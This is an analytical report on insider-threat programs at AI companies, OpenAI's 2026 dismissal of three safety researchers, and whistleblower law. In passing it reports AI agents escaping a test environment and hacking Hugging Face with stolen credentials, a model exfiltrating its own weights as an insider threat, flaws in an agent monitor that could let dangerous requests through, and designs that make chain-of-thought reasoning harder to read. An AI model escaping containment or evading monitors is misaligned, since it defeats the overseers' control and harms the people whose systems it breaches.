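Executives are the hardest people to control. Jensen Huang lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over an affair with a woman whom US officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset, and was back by early December. Huang told House committee leaders that he didn't believe she was a spy, according to IANS, and China has denied the allegation. Nvidia's board doesn't think the relationship compromised company secrets. Even if the allegation is false, the case exposes a gap in corporate programs. A chief executive may know more secrets than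 any engineer, but a recruiter of security staff quoted by 虎嗅网 said that security teams have no veto and executives do as they like.

### The ChatGPT leak tool

OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of news stories about its internal affairs. When a story appears, the security team gives the text to this version, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It identifies files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes the account to The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

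The tool avoids one weakness of predictive monitoring because it starts from a leak that has already happened. But it produces a list of people who could have seen the leaked information, and most of them may be innocent. Suppose an article contains three confidential facts. Of OpenAI's employees, 400 could see the first fact, 150 the second and 60 the third, but only 12 could see all three. If one of those 12 was the reporter's only source, the tool has narrowed the search, but the other 11 are innocent. If two sources each supplied part of the story, the list may include neither of them.

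A leak is easier to trace when fewer people had access to the document. If only five people could read it, all five become suspects, whereas a leak of a document open to the whole company implicates nobody in particular. The access limits that researchers recommend to prevent theft would therefore also make it easier to identify an employee who told a reporter about a safety problem.

The tool also can't find most spies, because it needs a published article to begin its search, and a foreign intelligence service that obtains training methods has strong reason to keep them secret. The recording device at OpenAI would have given the tool nothing to search for unless a newspaper had printed what the device recorded. A company may have good reasons to look for press leaks, such as protecting an unannounced product, but preventing espionage is a poor justification for this tool.

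If the report is accurate, the searches could also reach employees' messages to lawyers or regulators about the same subject, as the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring did. OpenAI could reduce this risk by excluding such messages from the search and by giving investigators only access records at first, not employees' email. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI does either.

OpenAI has also acted against two safety researchers and a program manager who allegedly shared information outside the company without selling it or giving it to a foreign state (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*).

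### Advice that carries over the government model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research institute RAND in 2024, advised AI developers to keep weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and set up insider-threat programs. The first two steps can protect weights without anyone judging which employees seem unhappy. Insider-threat programs can be designed in many ways, and a company that simply copied the federal program would also copy its weaknesses.

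European rules have since made protection against insiders an explicit commitment for many large developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI law. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, each company must set a "security goal" that names the kinds of attackers it will keep from reaching or stealing its models. At a minimum, these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The company must adopt security measures adequate to meet the goal. Signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

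The Code's goal is narrower than the federal definition, which helps whistleblowers. It concerns access to models and their theft, so an employee who tells a regulator that the company skipped a safety test falls outside it. A company can still adopt a wider definition, as federal agencies did when they added to the minimum standards.

The Code's idea of an insider is wider than any federal one in another respect, because it includes AI models. A model that copied its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control would count as an insider threat. Blocking large transfers from the systems that hold the weights would work against both a model and a human thief, without the company having to examine anyone's state of mind.

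California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Developers that fail to follow their published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fines make security promises enforceable, but they also give a cautious company a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

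People concerned about AI safety have given informal advice that is closer to the federal program's coworker reporting. They encourage companies to train staff to notice signs of money trouble, poor mental health or substance abuse in colleagues. They also suggest combining computer logs with personnel records such as poor reviews and missed promotions. Some would consider using psychological data, while acknowledging the ethical objections, and would temporarily reduce the access of employees with low trust scores. The advice is that a report about a colleague should usually lead to help, and that heavy monitoring can damage trust.

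That emphasis on help is sensible, but it may not be enough if employees distrust the security office, as the Defense Department's focus groups did in 2003. Trust scores based on personnel records also add a new way for retaliation to harm a whistleblower. Someone who reports a safety problem and then receives a poor review could get a lower score and lose access to the documents that support the complaint.

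### Federal components and their company counterparts

The comparison below treats the industry as a whole, although the evidence for some rows comes from only one company. "Not public" means a company may or may not have the component. "Absent" means a private company has no equivalent office or power.

| Federal component | Counterpart at AI developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One broad definition of insider threat | OpenAI's job advertisement groups employees, outside attackers and suppliers | Partly adopted; full definitions not public |
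| Background checks and clearances | Anthropic vets personnel; OpenAI requires a clearance for its senior investigator | Adopted in part |
| List of warning signs | Software looks for unusual behavior, but the signs that trigger an alert are secret | Not public |
| Yearly training | OpenAI trains staff to recognize approaches by spies | Adopted; frequency not public |
| Duty to report coworkers | Outside advisers recommend encouraging such reports | Not public |
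| User activity monitoring | Investigators use logs, data-loss alerts and behavior analysis | Adopted; recording of screens and keystrokes not public |
| Central office that combines records | OpenAI's investigator works with human resources, lawyers and computer staff | Partly adopted; access to personnel files not public |
| Inquiry and referral | Investigators interview staff and can involve the police | Adopted |
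| Power to revoke a security clearance | Companies can dismiss employees or limit their access, but only the government can revoke a clearance | Absent |
| Rule against targeting lawful disclosures | California law and the EU Code restrict retaliation; company limits on monitoring are unknown | Not public |
| Inspector general | California requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel | Absent |
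| Minimum standards | The EU Code sets a minimum goal and California enforces published promises; companies choose most of the measures | Partly adopted |

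## Whether AI developers treat whistleblowers as insider threats

A company can adopt the federal program's monitoring and investigations without lumping together spies, leakers, dissenters and whistleblowers as that program does. For example, it could watch closely for theft and still leave alone an employee who writes to a regulator. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The public dispute that followed has revealed more about how OpenAI handles such cases than its job advertisements do.

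### Five tests of conflation

These questions go through the parts of the federal program and ask whether a company's version could catch a whistleblower.

1. Definition: does the company's idea of an insider threat cover disclosures to regulators or outside safety evaluators?
2. Warning signs: do the indicators its investigators use include disagreement with the company?
3. Monitoring: can its software or its investigators reach communications that the law protects?
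4. Separation: do the people who investigate leaks also receive employees' concerns?
5. Exemption: does any rule shield lawful disclosures, and can an employee enforce it?

The federal insider threat program has a mixed record on the same questions. Its definition of an insider threat excludes complaints to an inspector general because those are authorized. But its lists of warning signs include frustration with the organization, its software records whole messages, and the inspectors general who receive complaints also take referrals. Section 7(e) of the executive order exempts lawful disclosures, but employees can't enforce it in court.

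Safety evaluators are outside researchers whom a developer invites to test its models or examine an incident, and they often need confidential information. They have no close federal equivalent, and most whistleblower laws don't mention them because they are neither a government agency nor the press. An employee who sends an evaluator a message may be doing their job or breaching policy, depending on what the company has approved.

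### The October 2026 dismissals

The dispute grew out of a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI dismissed three people: Tomek Korbak, a researcher who was METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, a colleague of his who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

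On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, an OpenAI model, used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. Safety researchers care about this because one way to catch a model misbehaving is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had co-written a paper in July 2025 that called this method useful but possibly fragile.

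OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting. In September the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds, from the same *Journal* report, that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

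OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1. Its first statement said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, it told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement on October 9, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not publicly described the information or the conduct.

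The researchers gave their side in an open letter to three of OpenAI's own oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of the article and say they don't know who was. They write that they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each also described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in speech and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wasn't told which messages had caused the problem. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
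- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive message by accident, the letter says, and told the executive within minutes.

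METR is the organization best placed to confirm what Korbak shared, but it declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. Its silence isn't evidence for either side, because METR needs OpenAI's permission to examine the company's records and has reason to stay out of a personnel dispute.

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Both accept that the researchers worked with outside safety groups and that OpenAI approved at least some of this work. Wang accepts that she opened a message meant for someone else. In its public statements, OpenAI doesn't accuse anyone of selling information or helping a foreign state. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside auditors inside the company.

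They disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies". The letter says the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and the company was writing its policies in real time. OpenAI could do much to settle this, without revealing any model design, by publishing the rule that governed contact with METR. It may have good reasons to withhold the details of the alleged breaches, including the former employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Those reasons don't explain why Korbak himself, by his account, received nothing in writing.

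OpenAI's security team began by looking for the source of one article, but being that source is not among the reasons the researchers report. Food and Drug Administration officials likewise monitored the agency's scientists while searching for one leak and found other conduct to object to. Such later findings can be genuine, but most employees would have something to explain if investigators searched their phones, and only those suspected of the original leak would face that search.

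Automatic deletion of messages is harder to judge. Investigators had some reason to take it seriously, because concealment is one of the few signs that can help distinguish a thief from an employee with a lawful purpose. Deletion also destroyed evidence that might have cleared the researchers. But people who handle sensitive material often delete messages to limit the damage if someone steals a phone, and safety researchers discussing an unreleased model had reason to do this.

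### Whether dissent played a part

The researchers had publicly criticized the industry shortly before OpenAI dismissed them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) collected their remarks. On September 10, Balesni wrote that there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned against rushing toward AI that improves itself.

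Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The order of events offers only limited support for this. Balesni and Korbak posted after the article that reportedly prompted the investigation, and Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked the public comments to the dismissals. Korbak's post also suggests that OpenAI tolerated open criticism at the time.

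Dissent could still have influenced whom the investigators suspected. According to Free Press Journal, the *Journal* described the three as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible. An investigator looking for someone who would leak a story about a less visible design might well have started with them. Korbak and colleagues reply that they had every reason not to leak it, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to jointly limit such designs. Both views of their motive are plausible, so motive is a weak basis for choosing suspects.

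"Whistleblower" is also an awkward label for the three. They say they leaked nothing and that their outside contacts were assigned work. If so, OpenAI punished employees for doing their jobs, and laws that protect disclosures of wrongdoing may not help them much. If OpenAI is right, they shared confidential information without permission, but apparently with people who work on reducing the dangers of AI, which may deserve discipline but has little in common with spying.

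OpenAI did not treat the researchers as insider threats. They lost their jobs but, unlike the engineer accused of planting a recorder in a conference room, did not face a criminal complaint. OpenAI's staff found that recorder about a day before the dismissals. The security team had already met with the researchers in September, so the discovery probably doesn't explain why OpenAI suspected them, although it may have made executives less forgiving.

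The letter expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. EconoTimes reported that by October 23 the company was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and had said it would share details in the coming weeks. Contracts that give evaluators broad access would address much of this fear, but they would not show whether employees feel free to speak to the evaluators, which was the letter's other concern. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

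### Employees who warned about security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI safety researcher, lost his job in April 2024 after a similar dispute. He says he wrote an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft of model weights and algorithms "egregiously insufficient", and sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he then received a formal warning from human resources, and OpenAI later told him the memo was why it had fired him rather than warned him again. The immediate cause was a document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers. He says he had removed the sensitive material and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, although the company had published a similar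 timeline. He also says a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but a spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. If his account is accurate, it is a clearer example of treating a whistleblower as an insider threat than the 2026 case, because a company's board is an obvious place to take a warning about its security.

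Other employees had been giving similar warnings for years. According to the Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November 2026, some feared that weak controls would let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information fairly easily. One concern was that the company kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used workplace services. Some employees left meetings with leaders and board members believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

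Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the program "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also said it had restricted access to sensitive work. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, recently took charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems.

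The bugging case is relevant to the employees' wider complaint about how much information was available inside the company. If OpenAI had limited searches of its internal documents to people who needed them, the accused engineer would have found it harder to look up executives' travel, as he allegedly did. The case doesn't prove that the employees' specific complaints were correct, because planting a hidden microphone doesn't depend on a badly organized code repository.

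These employees did what a security program should encourage. They noticed weaknesses before a thief used them and told people who could fix them. Someone who raises a security concern may also break a rule about documents, as OpenAI says Aschenbrenner did, and a good warning shouldn't excuse a real breach. But if employees expect security warnings to count against them later, the company will probably hear about fewer weaknesses.

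### Laws that protect AI company staff

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies called for stronger whistleblower protections. They argued that ordinary laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Later rules partly fill this gap, but they all deal much more with how a company treats an employee after a disclosure than with how it monitors the employee beforehand.

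California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the closest state counterpart to the federal exemption. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees for protected disclosures, and from adopting policies or contracts that prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-enabled biological attack.

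The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most engineers. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on their reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

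Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably had jobs that SB 53 covers. But the law protects disclosures only to listed recipients, which include neither METR nor independent researchers like Greenblatt, so a message to either would not be protected even if it revealed a catastrophic danger. The law would protect a warning to a supervisor about the same danger, so the researchers' best argument under SB 53 would be that OpenAI punished them for objections they had raised internally. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them for mishandling information even without those objections.

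Senator Charles Grassley, who also questioned the FBI about its insider-threat program, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. As introduced, it would cover current employees, former employees and contractors. It would protect them when they report violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor, and could take a retaliation complaint to the Labor Department and then to court.

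The bill's provision on security lapses would help employees like Aschenbrenner and those who spoke to Reuters. Under SB 53, a memo about poorly guarded model weights is protected only if the weakness amounts to a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Under the bill, the risk of theft would be enough. Neither SB 53 nor the bill would protect someone who took the memo to a reporter, and the bill doesn't list private safety evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures.

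The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to promote "a healthy risk culture" but gives employees no right to sue. Its examples of such a culture include not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks from the company's models that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. Other examples are telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and using anonymous surveys to check whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the EU's AI law since August 2026, gives stronger rights and requires reporting channels to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but it will seldom help researchers who work in San Francisco.

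| Rule | Disclosures covered | Recipients | Effect on retaliation | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act, reported by staff who handle safety risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues who can act | Bans it; employees can sue | No direct limit |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Security lapses, substantial dangers and violations of federal law | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Would ban it; employees could go to the Labor Department and to court | None |
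| EU Code of Practice | Severe risks from the company's models | Competent authorities | Lists non-retaliation as an example of good practice; no right to sue | None |

SB 53's anonymous reporting channel comes closest to restricting monitoring. A company that used its network logs to identify an anonymous reporter would arguably defeat the channel's purpose, but the law doesn't expressly forbid this. The federal executive order does restrict detection, but employees can't enforce it as they can SB 53.

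The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for access to employees' personal accounts, including their text and instant messages. It makes an exception for material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, as long as the employer uses it only for that investigation. OpenAI's request to see Signal chats may well fall within this exception, which is broad enough to cover most leak inquiries.

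### Company secrets and public danger

OpenAI wrote the policies it says the researchers broke, investigated the researchers, judged the evidence and chose the penalty. It had no inspector general who could give an independent opinion. The researchers could write only to OpenAI's own oversight bodies, which had no published duty to answer. A federal employee who loses a security clearance after complaining can at least appeal to inspectors general.

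Classification law also doesn't limit what companies can call confidential. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI treated a planning date as sensitive even though something very close to it was already public. An employer with that much discretion can find a violation in the files of almost anyone who works with outsiders.

The absence of a classification law also helps employees. Thomas Drake of the NSA faced charges under the Espionage Act for keeping documents at home. An AI researcher who breaks a confidentiality policy is more likely to lose a job, and perhaps some company shares, than to be prosecuted. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but prosecutors must prove an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which would be difficult if the employee only wanted advice about a safety problem. Korbak, Balesni and Wang published a detailed letter within about a week,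 whereas an intelligence officer might have had to submit a similar letter for official review first.

Developers also have a serious argument for controlling what their safety researchers share. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it tested. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting the system in use, but METR did not check this. If an employee had described such a weakness to a friend before the fix, someone could have used the description to get a dangerous request past the monitor. This could have happened even if the friend meant well, if a foreign intelligence service had access to the friend's phone.

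The researchers' own letter supports part of this argument. They say the article about Astra damaged their work on limiting hard-to-monitor designs. They don't explain how, but a report that such a design performs better could encourage other companies to try it. A leak about a danger can therefore make the danger worse, even if the leaker meant to warn people.

This is a good reason for a company to control which details its staff share with evaluators and which apps they use, and to discipline someone who knowingly breaks those rules, but not to treat frequent contact with evaluators as suspicious in itself. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken "too much" to safety organizations. If that was the real objection, the company punished him for the amount of contact, regardless of what he disclosed. OpenAI's case is much stronger if it has evidence that he gave away a protected design,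 but it has not publicly said that it does.

### Verdicts

Nearly all the evidence concerns OpenAI, where disputes have become public more often than at its competitors, so the company may be no stricter than they are. Some of the conclusions rely on news reports with unnamed sources.

| Test | Verdict for OpenAI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Evaluators: yes, if the disclosure breaks company procedures. Regulators: not public | The stated grounds for the 2026 dismissals |
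| Warning signs | Not public | Aschenbrenner says a lawyer asked about loyalty; OpenAI denies firing people for raising concerns |
| Monitoring | Yes | Reported searches of Slack, email and personal Signal chats |
| Separation | Not public, with signs of overlap | OpenAI's head of safety told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him |
| Exemption | Partly | SB 53 bans retaliation for some disclosures but doesn't directly limit monitoring |

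The judgment about OpenAI's definition is an inference from the company's actions, because it has not published the full definition its investigators use. Its statements concern information that left "established company procedures" and do not treat recipients who work on safety separately. Reports to regulators are probably better protected. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that forbids retaliation, and SB 53 would override a company rule that prevented a covered report to the attorney general. It is unclear from either whether an investigator who found such a report would close the inquiry or continue it.

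The strongest evidence about what OpenAI treats as a warning sign is one man's account of one interview. The lawyer may have asked about loyalty to understand a possible leak, so the question doesn't show that OpenAI scores employees on their opinions. The company could address this by publishing a short list of what it doesn't count as a warning sign, which would be of little use to a thief.

The conclusion about monitoring is firmer because it concerns what OpenAI's investigators can access. The reported ChatGPT tool for investigating leaks can search employees' Slack messages and email, and a phone that an employee has unlocked for a leak inquiry may also hold messages to a lawyer or a state official. OpenAI may have rules that keep investigators away from such messages, but if so, it has not published them.

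Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a company separates the people who receive concerns from those who investigate employees, because companies rarely publish who handles which complaint. According to Forlini, Korbak said that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and then a security guard took his badge. A worried researcher would naturally turn to a head of safety. Managers often have to deliver the news of a dismissal, so the meeting doesn't show that the head of safety investigated Korbak. Colleagues who hear about it may still hesitate to take a concern to the same person.

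An AI company's employee may be better protected than an intelligence officer, because California's SB 53 lets a court decide whether a punishment was retaliation. The intelligence officer has only the agency's review and a panel whose advice the agency head can reject. But SB 53 protects only employees who report a very large danger to a recipient listed in the law. A researcher who tells METR about a smaller danger has to rely on the company's goodwill.

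## Ways to protect secrets without targeting whistleblowers

Controls that protect a file no matter who opens it make an organization less dependent on goodwill. Other remedies change what starts an inquiry, who may conduct it, and where employees can take a concern. All of them have drawbacks, and some can make things harder for the whistleblowers they are meant to help.

### Controls that need no judgment of character

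Under narrow access, employees can open only the files that their current work requires. An organization can also end that access when the task is finished, which security firms call just-in-time access. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, a company that sells access-control software, recommended both measures for people and AI agents in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Access depends on the task, so employees in the same job see the same files whether they are bitter or cheerful.

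Two-person approval suits the few actions that are too dangerous to leave to one employee, such as moving model weights off a developer's servers. One person makes the request, a second checks the destination and the reason, and the system releases nothing until the second person approves. If one employee in 100,000 is a spy and the system picks the approver at random, the chance that both people are spies is about one in 10 billion. It is much more likely that a tired approver will click "yes" without looking, and people who have to approve many requests will read them less carefully.

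Limits on bulk copying cap how much one person can print, download or send in a given period. They reduce the size of a theft but don't prevent it. Nathan Laatsch, who copied documents by hand at the Defense Intelligence Agency, collected roughly 30 for an undercover agent. Chelsea Manning, who could download from a classified network, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands. The two had different aims, so the comparison is only suggestive, but copying by hand is too slow to take a whole database.

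These controls slow work down, and agencies loosened some of them after September 11, 2001, because poor information sharing had also proved dangerous. The controls also create two problems for whistleblowers. People often find wrongdoing by reading something outside their own job, which strict access rules would hide from them, and an approver may learn what a colleague is collecting. An agency can reduce both problems by giving its inspector general wide access and letting employees send that office a file number instead of a copy.

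### Alerts triggered by conduct

A conduct alert responds to acts such as disabling an audit log, sending restricted files to a personal account or opening a decoy file, and not to frustration with management. Carl Windsor of the security company Fortinet told SecureWorld that most insider data loss comes from routine negligence, like emailing a file to the wrong address or uploading it to personal cloud storage. An alert on the transfer catches both careless employees and thieves without assessing their motives.

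The FBI's tests only partly support this approach. Disgruntlement was a less useful indicator than the bureau's researchers had expected, but spikes in data volume also flagged many ordinary employees. A program would do better to flag someone only after two acts that seldom occur together, such as a bulk download followed by an attempt to move the files off the network.

Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, objects that organizations act too late. He wants them to understand behavior continuously, "before a concern becomes a breach". Software can partly address this by holding a suspicious transfer until someone checks it. Going further is difficult, according to Mika Aalto of the security-training company Hoxhunt, because everyone under observation is an authorized user doing a job. He described insiders as "needles in boxes of needles". Both executives have products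 to sell, but Aalto's point follows from the rarity of insider threats, which means that even accurate monitoring can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

Alerts based on conduct will miss a patient spy who reads only what the job requires and remembers it. Screening for attitudes might flag that person, but only along with thousands of innocent people. A program that relies on conduct can still respond to threats of violence, because threatening a colleague is conduct. DCSA, which oversees security at defense contractors, offers a training aid titled "Why Threats of Violence Are Not Protected".

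### Separate offices and outside review

Employees have little reason to trust a complaint office that also looks for leakers. The office that receives concerns should have its own staff and storage, and leak investigators should not be able to search either one. Investigators may still come across a whistleblower by accident, so someone outside the program should review an inquiry before investigators read the employee's messages or call the employee in.

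The reviewer has to examine every inquiry that reaches that stage, because if only complainants' cases were reviewed, investigators would learn that a delay meant the person had probably complained. The reviewer would ask whether the recorded conduct alone justifies the next step. The reviewer could also check, without telling the investigators, whether the report came from a manager the employee had accused.

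A reviewer also needs authority to stop or narrow an inquiry. The Food and Drug Administration kept monitoring its scientists even after the inspector general's office declined to investigate them.

Because review takes time, a thief might file a complaint to cause a delay. Security staff can still block a dangerous transfer at once, and wait for the reviewer only before reading private messages or questioning anyone.

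On January 28, 2026, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published guidance on assembling insider threat teams from several disciplines, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. Such a team can clear people quickly, because a personnel officer may know that an employee's sudden interest in new files followed a transfer. But if that officer also receives complaints, the team may learn who has complained. A company could include personnel staff on the team and exclude the office that handles complaints.

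Small contractors have a harder time keeping whistleblower complaints separate from their insider-threat programs. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), dated May 20, confirms that a contractor's facility security officer may also run its insider-threat program. Employees also report coworkers to that officer. A firm with ten cleared employees may have nobody else for the job, but it can still direct complaints to the inspector general of the agency it works for.

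### A published list of safe recipients

Protect Democracy's guide *Speaking up from within the government* (2026) advises federal employees to ask before any disclosure whether the information is classified or related to national defense, and whether a specific statute forbids its release. These legal questions are difficult to answer without a lawyer, and a wrong answer can lead to prosecution. A published list of recipients to whom disclosure is never a violation would let employees check a name instead of having to answer these questions.

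An agency's list of permitted recipients would contain those that whistleblower laws already recognize. A company has more freedom and could add outside safety evaluators. Either list should also state that other disclosures may be lawful, because employees may otherwise assume that everything else is forbidden. In OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed, a list would have established in writing whether the evaluation group METR was a permitted recipient, though perhaps not which technical details METR could receive.

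The main difficulty is that a report may contain dangerous details, such as an unfixed flaw in a monitoring system or the prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen. These would be dangerous in an ordinary mailbox, and a state attorney general's office may have no secure way to receive them. An employee could instead report in two steps. The first message would name the model, the test and the severity of the danger, but omit anything that would let a reader reproduce it. The recipient would then inspect the rest on a secure machine and decide how much they needed, so an employee couldn't justify sending an entire code repository.

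A vague first message is easier to dismiss, and a company that controls the secure machine could alter the documents before anyone sees them. The employee can send a cryptographic hash with the first message to reveal any such changes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code, so the recipient can later confirm that the document is the original. A hash doesn't help if the company destroys the file, and each new recipient gives foreign spies another target.

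### Less secrecy

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wanted to reduce the number of secrets. He advised anyone who wants a secret respected to make sure that it deserves respect, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists contrasted with the 2012 insider-threat policy. He thought secrecy should return to a "limited but necessary role", which would also make the most important secrets safer.

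He argues that employees who see officials classify trivial or embarrassing material may stop taking the label seriously, and that an agency with fewer secrets can guard each one better. Such an agency also needs fewer people with clearances. If the cleared workforce fell from 5 million to 2.5 million, a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people would flag about 25,000 of them instead of 50,000. An AI developer could apply the same idea by publishing its safety test results and reserving its strictest controls for model weights and unreleased training methods.

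The claim about resources is mostly arithmetic. The claim about attitudes is plausible, but Moynihan offered it as a judgment, not a measurement. Reducing secrecy also requires someone to review the material. An official may be blamed for releasing the wrong file but usually isn't blamed for keeping a harmless one secret, and a mistaken release can't be taken back. Fewer secrets would not have deterred Laatsch, who offered a foreign government documents that almost any reform would have kept classified.

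### The Carnegie Mellon research on positive incentives

Monitoring and punishment may provoke some of the misconduct they are supposed to prevent. Moore, Perl and colleagues at CERT, a cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed adding "positive incentives" (*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, 2016). These are management practices that encourage employees to act in the organization's interest instead of forcing them to. Examples include fair pay, flexible hours, help with personal problems and constructive supervision.

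The researchers began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately done harm. Using public sources, they rated each person from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection to coworkers and perceived organizational support, the belief that an employer values people's work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Perceived support was negative in all three cases and engagement in two. Connection to coworkers was negative in only one, and the other two insiders stayed on fairly good terms with colleagues while betraying their employer. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they led the researchers to focus on perceived support in a survey.

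Employees who steal data are unlikely to admit it on a questionnaire, so the researchers asked insider-threat professionals, one per organization, to estimate how often cyber theft and sabotage occurred among their colleagues. They also estimated how supported and how fairly treated the average employee felt, using a 36-question scale for support and a 20-question scale for fairness. The professionals belonged to an information-sharing group that heard about the survey on a conference call in August 2016. Of 25 responses, 23 were usable.

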